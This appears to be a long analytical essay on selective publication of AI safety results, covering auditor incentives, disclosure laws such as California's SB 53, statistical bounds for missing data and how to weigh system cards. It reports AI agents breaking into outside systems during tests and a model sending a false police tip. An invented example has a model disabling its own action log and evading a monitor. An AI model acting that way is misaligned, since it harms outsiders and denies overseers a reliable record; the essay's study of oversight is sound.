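Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Singapore has announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms. Accreditation could exclude testers that are incompetent or misreport results. If strict and lenient methods both qualified, it would do less about industrial selection, because a company could still pick the most lenient accredited firm. The accrediting body would also have to decide which methods are good enough.

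Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, all developers could pay into a fund that an independent body uses to pay for testing. This would stop a company from rewarding a lenient tester with money, but the company could still offer that tester better access unless the access terms were the same for every tester.

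A more thorough reform would take the choice of tester away from the company. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

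The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much random assignment achieved alone. Gujarat's auditors also measured a physical quantity, so someone else could repeat their readings. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI, because only a few organisations have the necessary skill and developers worry about sharing their secrets with outsiders. An independent body could still choose from a short list of vetted evaluators, so the developer could not reward a lenient one with the next contract.

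### Governments also choose what to publish

A government evaluator has its own reasons to withhold findings, even though it does not depend on a developer for its income. In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run a two-day exercise in which researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that the institute had written a report on the exercise but never published it. People involved told the magazine that the institute had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

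The findings might have been useful to companies using similar systems. Because the reported reason for not publishing them was political, their absence is almost no evidence of how safe the systems were. The case also shows that a government may leave alarming findings unpublished.

Testing under the Trump administration raises a similar problem. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without its terms, the public can't tell what it means for a model to have been tested, or whether a bad result would delay a release. Security may be a good reason to keep the tests secret, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the framework's rules.

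### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach based on public reporting, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm.

The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to use any. Developers may redact trade secrets or material that threatens security, but they must describe what kind of material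 they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

Developers must also report privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These reports include notices of critical safety incidents, normally due within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer's published framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the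 audits begin in 2028.

The European Union published its code of practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties under the EU's AI Act that have applied since August 2025 and that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each of their riskiest models, but the code asks them to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for an evaluator and can't find one.

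### California's first year

SB 53 quickly led companies to publish documents. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the law did not obviously lead to better explanations, since companies announced their revisions no better after it took effect than before.

The law also gave critics a legal basis for holding companies to their safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring protections against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the protections to apply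 only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

SB 53 allowed the state's attorney general to pursue this allegation, which would previously have been only an argument about a broken promise. But the case depended on OpenAI having published both the framework and the model's risk classification. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse, so enforcement may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic made its framework less strict in the same month, though it gave other reasons.

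The public learns much less about incidents. Companies report them to the state in confidence, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries starting in January 2027, but these will be anonymized and will combine the incidents. Readers may therefore learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies had them.

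The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mostly covering death, injury or a catastrophic risk that materialises. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably does not qualify, and it is at least debatable whether the break-ins by agents during cybersecurity tests do. Anthropic's October report on lesser incidents may therefore have been voluntary even with the law in force.

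### Which filters the duties remove

| Duty | What it takes out of the developer's hands | What the developer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Whether to state any commitments | How precise they are, and when to weaken them |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model (California) | Whether to report at all | Which tests to run, which version to test and which results to describe |
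| Report serious incidents to the state (California, New York) | Whether officials hear about known incidents | How hard to look for them |
| Report risks from internal use to the state (California) | Whether to keep officials uninformed about unreleased models | What to assess, and whether the public learns anything |
| Use outside evaluators (EU code) | Whether to rely entirely on its own tests | The evaluator and much of the scope, timing and publication terms |
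| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois) | Whether anyone checks compliance | The auditor, and what the framework promises |

Covered developers must now publish a report with every major model they release in California. This addresses the simplest kind of selection, in which a developer with bad results stays silent. But a summary of risk assessments can truthfully describe three tests that went well and omit a fourth that went badly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban might catch an extreme case if someone discovered the missing test.

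Incident reporting has a different weakness, which is that companies have to report only the incidents they know about. This can give them an incentive not to look for more. Requiring companies to search for incidents, or at least to describe their search, would reduce that incentive.

These laws do almost nothing about hidden testing, because none of them creates a register of planned tests like the one for drug trials. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer met its legal duties and followed its framework. Unless the framework commits the developer to recording every safety test, an auditor may have no reason to ask how many were run.

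An embedded evaluator is better placed to ask how many tests a developer ran. With an employee's access to the developer's systems, the evaluator could count the tests that staff ran and the tests reported in the system card, and publish both numbers without revealing anything about the tests themselves. The announced terms at Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention such a count. A developer could not easily claim that the number of tests was a trade secret, and publishing it would give readers of system cards the denominator they have never had.

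## How should a reader allow for what was not published?

Readers can work out how far the missing results could change a conclusion, even without knowing how many tests a developer ran or why another company published nothing. They can also give more weight to statements that the developer of an unsafe system would be unlikely to publish.

### The range that the evidence allows

Suppose 100 companies use AI chatbots. Twenty publish their results on the same safety test, and 18 of those pass. If the other 80 would all fail, the pass rate for the whole group is 18%. If they would all pass, it is 98%. Without further assumptions, the evidence is consistent with any rate in between.

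Manski (1989) introduced this way of handling selected data in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. The width of the range equals the share of results that are missing, which is 80 percentage points here. A bigger sample does not narrow the range if the same share is missing. If 200 of 1,000 companies published and 180 of them passed, the range would still be 18% to 98%.

Assumptions about the silent companies narrow the range:

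| Assumption about the 80 silent companies | Pass rate for all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 98% |
| They pass no more often than the companies that published | 18% to 90% |
| They pass exactly as often as the companies that published | 90% |

Anyone who reports that "90% of companies pass" is relying on the assumption in the last row, perhaps without realising it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that this assumption is rarely credible unless an experimenter has decided at random whose results are missing. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

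The middle row is easier to defend, and it fits the American health plans that published their quality scores. But it would have been wrong for the greenhouse gas registry, where the utilities that stayed out had a better record than those that joined.

A wide range can still answer a practical question. For at least half of the 100 companies to pass, at least 32 of the 80 silent ones (40%) would have to pass. A reader can then judge whether 40% is plausible for companies that chose not to publish. Some statisticians, including William Cochran, have nevertheless found such ranges too wide to be useful. Cochran came to this view after helping to propose a similar method for surveys in 1954.

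The calculation depends on knowing how many companies are in the industry. If the 20 companies came from an industry of 1,000, the pass rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%. The calculation also assumes that the published results are accurate. If six of the 18 passes came from companies that had hidden earlier failures and would fail a fair retest, the range for an industry of 100 would be 12% to 92%.

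A reader can narrow the range further by comparing several groups with different publishing habits. In an example of Manski's, the records of three doctors are consistent with survival rates of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%. A reader could combine figures from three countries' chatbot operators in the same way, but only with good reason to think that their chatbots were equally safe.

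### Testing a few silent companies

Data on the silent companies can improve the estimate more than better assumptions about them. Suppose a regulator picks ten of the 80 silent companies at random, gives them the same test, and four pass. If the same share of all 80 would pass, that makes 32 passes, and adding the 18 known passes gives an overall rate of 50%.

Ten companies are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 29% to 75%. This is enough to reject the claim that 90% of companies pass, but not to show whether most do. If the regulator tested 40 silent companies and 16 passed, the interval would shrink to roughly 40% to 60%.

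Survey researchers have used this approach since the 1940s, when they began following up random samples of people who had not answered postal questionnaires. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, extend it to cases where some people also refuse the follow-up. If four of the ten companies passed, four failed and two refused, the silent companies' pass rate would be between 40% and 60%. The overall estimate would then be 50% to 66%, before any allowance for the small sample.

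The method works even if the silent companies differ greatly from the others, but the regulator must choose which silent companies to test. If it asked for ten volunteers, the companies would again be selecting themselves. Coppock and colleagues must also assume that the follow-up itself does not change the result. A company given a month's notice might repair its chatbot before the test, which would then measure the repaired version.

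### What selection models add

If nobody can test the companies that did not publish, a statistician can try to infer their results from the pattern of published results. The best-known method, which James Heckman published in 1979, models a company's decision to publish together with its result.

Suppose a government pays the cost of publication in one region, where 60% of companies publish and their average score is 77. Elsewhere, 20% publish and their average is 85. If the companies are otherwise alike, the average falls as more of them publish, so companies with higher scores are probably more willing to publish. Heckman's method extends this pattern to the companies that don't publish even when it is free, and estimates an average of about 70 for all companies.

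No data on those remaining companies went into that figure. If they all scored zero, the true average would be 46. The 70 depends on Heckman's assumption that the unmeasured influences on publishing and on scores jointly follow a bell curve. It also depends on the subsidy affecting whether companies publish but not how safe their chatbots are. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes a version of Heckman's method that needs neither a bell curve nor a factor like the subsidy, but it still requires some assumption about how selection works.

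These assumptions can determine the answer. *Selection models in accounting research* (Lennox, Francis and Wang, 2012) reviewed 75 accounting articles and found that many researchers had applied Heckman's method mechanically. It also showed that fairly minor changes to such a model could produce almost any result.

A different method estimates how the chance of publication depends on the result. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) compares published experiments with later repeats. Without selection, the original result should be larger than the repeat about as often as it is smaller. If the originals are usually larger, the size of the imbalance shows how strongly publication favours large effects. When there are no repeats, the paper compares small studies with large ones, assuming that both measure similar effects.

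An analysis of 18 economics experiments estimated that a statistically significant result was more than 30 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. After correction for this bias, the plausible range for 12 of the 18 effects included zero, compared with two before. But the estimate was imprecise because there were only 18 experiments, and the true ratio could have been as low as about 12. The method also estimates only relative chances of publication, so it can show that journals favour significant results, but not how many studies researchers ran.

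A few dozen AI disclosures seldom support either method, because developers use different tests and often leave out margins of error. None of the seven pilot case studies compared earlier even reported a failure rate. Several disclosures may also come from one company or one testing firm, so 30 documents could reflect only a handful of separate decisions to publish.

Repeating tests is still useful on a small scale. Suppose an outside tester reruns ten published safety tests under the same conditions. If the developers had not selected their results, scores should improve about as often as they get worse, and eight or more of the ten would get worse only about 5% of the time.

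### How to weigh a single document

A reader with only one report can ask how likely the developer would be to publish the same words if its model were unsafe. Almost any developer can write that it has "tested the model extensively". If 95% of developers with safe models and 90% of those with unsafe models would write this, reading it should raise a reader's estimate that the model is safe from 50% to about 51%.

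Admissions against the developer's interest usually deserve more weight, because a company has little reason to invent them. For example, Anthropic first described the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also reported that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

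The same document also reports that when Anthropic recreated one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This better news needs more checking, because it favours Anthropic's current products and Anthropic itself is cautious about how far the simulation predicts real behaviour.

An admission of failure is also evidence that the developer is candid. Suppose half of all developers are candid and publish 80% of their serious failures, while the rest are secretive and publish 10%. An admission then raises the chance that a developer is candid from 50% to 89%. If secretive developers had their own reasons to publish 60% of failures of a certain kind, an admission of that kind would raise the chance only to 57%.

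Companies do sometimes have such reasons. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's ability. Brennan (2026), in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*, reports one such sceptical reaction. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes experts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as its use in war.

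An admission is more likely to be strategic if it makes the product look powerful, supports a policy the company wants, or concerns something that outsiders were about to discover. A company's admission that its monitor missed something is harder to explain as marketing than a statement that its model is dangerously capable, which makes the product look powerful.

Three other features make a result more convincing:

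- **The developer announced the test in advance.** As with a registered medical trial, the developer cannot quietly replace the test with one that went better.
- **The report gives a denominator.** If a model never fails in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. "No failures" could therefore hide a rate of 10% after 30 tests, but only 0.1% after 3,000.
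- **The developer could not have withdrawn the result.** A developer that can hire three evaluators and bury two of their reports can pick the most favourable, just as it can with its own tests.

### An invented system card

Here is an invented paragraph in the style of a real system card:

> Larch 2 is better at finding security flaws than any other model we have tested. In the final round of testing, it scored below our 10% threshold on 40 tasks that measure whether it can carry out a cyberattack on its own. We observed no attempts to deceive users. In 3 of 2,000 agent runs, Larch 2 switched off a log of its own actions, and our monitor missed one of these runs. An outside evaluator reviewed our results and raised no serious concerns.

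The opening sentence is probably true, but it is as useful to the developer's sales team as to a regulator, so it is weak evidence that the developer is being candid.

The word "final" affects how much weight the test score deserves, because the developer may have run earlier rounds. Suppose a dangerous model would complete 15% of such tasks on average and a harmless one 5%. To score below 10%, a model must complete no more than three of the 40 tasks. A harmless model would do this 86% of the time and a dangerous one 13% of the time. If Larch 2 was equally likely to be either, a score below 10% in a single round raises the probability that it is harmless to 87%. But if the developer was willing to run up to five rounds and stop at the first score below 10%, a dangerous model would reach that score half the time, and the probability that Larch 2 is harmless rises to only 67%.

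The sentence about deception omits the number of conversations examined. If a model tried to deceive users in 1% of conversations, a sample of 50 would contain no attempts 61% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 would almost never contain none.

The sentence about the log is the most informative in the paragraph because it gives a count and a total, and shows a fault in the monitor as well as in the model. A reader should treat the count of three as a minimum, since a monitor that missed one run may have missed others that nobody has found.

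The outside review adds little unless the developer explains in the card what the evaluator saw and whether the evaluator could have published an objection. If the reader can ask the developer only one question, a good choice is how many rounds of testing came before the final one.

### Misleading people with genuine results

These checks apply to one document at a time, but a collection of documents can mislead even if each one is accurate. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model based on the tobacco industry, which promoted independent studies that suited it, to show how this can happen.

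In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They share their results and gradually learn which treatment is better. Policy makers do no experiments and begin sceptical of the new treatment. They listen to some of the scientists and also to a propagandist, who passes on every result that favours the old treatment and nothing else. The propagandist does not invent data or influence the scientists.

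In many simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse. The propagandist can use honest studies that happen to give misleading results by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will show it working less than half the time. With 20 scientists, that is about five misleading studies per round. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in 1,000 would be misleading.

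Larger studies therefore protected the policy makers, as did listening to more of the scientists. Adding scientists did not necessarily help if each policy maker still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist then had more results to choose from. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reported one study from each side slowed the policy makers' progress towards the truth.

Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run its own studies and publish only the convenient ones. Its best strategy was to split its budget into the smallest possible studies. With enough money for 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures.

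The policy makers in the model are more gullible than a careful reader would be, because they never allow for the propagandist's selection. In most of the simulations they could also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When the researchers prevented this, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.

AI companies have many small, noisy tests to choose from, and vendors of legal AI tools have already advertised the parts of a shared benchmark that suited them. A reader's best protection is to read the whole benchmark instead of the vendor's summary, and to prefer a few large tests to many small ones. Critics of AI companies can be selective too, and someone who shared only genuine reports of AI failures could make a fairly safe system look hopeless.

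### The cost of dismissing everything

Selection effects are not a reason to dismiss every disclosure as public relations. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against one form of this cynicism, the belief that AI companies warn about extinction to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. Alexander says many experts with no stake in these companies are equally worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed.

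This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, although survey respondents also choose whether to take part. It is weaker evidence about any particular safety report, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still choose to publish the tests that make its own model look safest. Alexander's method is more widely useful than the conclusion, because it checks a company's statement against the views of people who gain nothing from it and against what the company's leaders said before they had anything to gain.

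A reader who ignores all disclosures also loses information. In the earlier example, the 100 firms could hide failed tests, but those that published a pass were still far more likely to be sound than those that published nothing.

Cynicism can also lead firms to disclose less. In the earlier model of costly disclosure, a cost of 0.1 kept firms with quality below 0.2 silent. If half the buyers ignore whatever firms disclose, disclosure brings half the benefit for the same cost, so the cutoff doubles to 0.4. If four-fifths of buyers ignore disclosures, no firm gains by publishing, and the remaining fifth lose reports they would have read carefully.

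Readers discourage disclosure if they mark down a developer for reporting an incident but give the benefit of the doubt to a rival that reported none.
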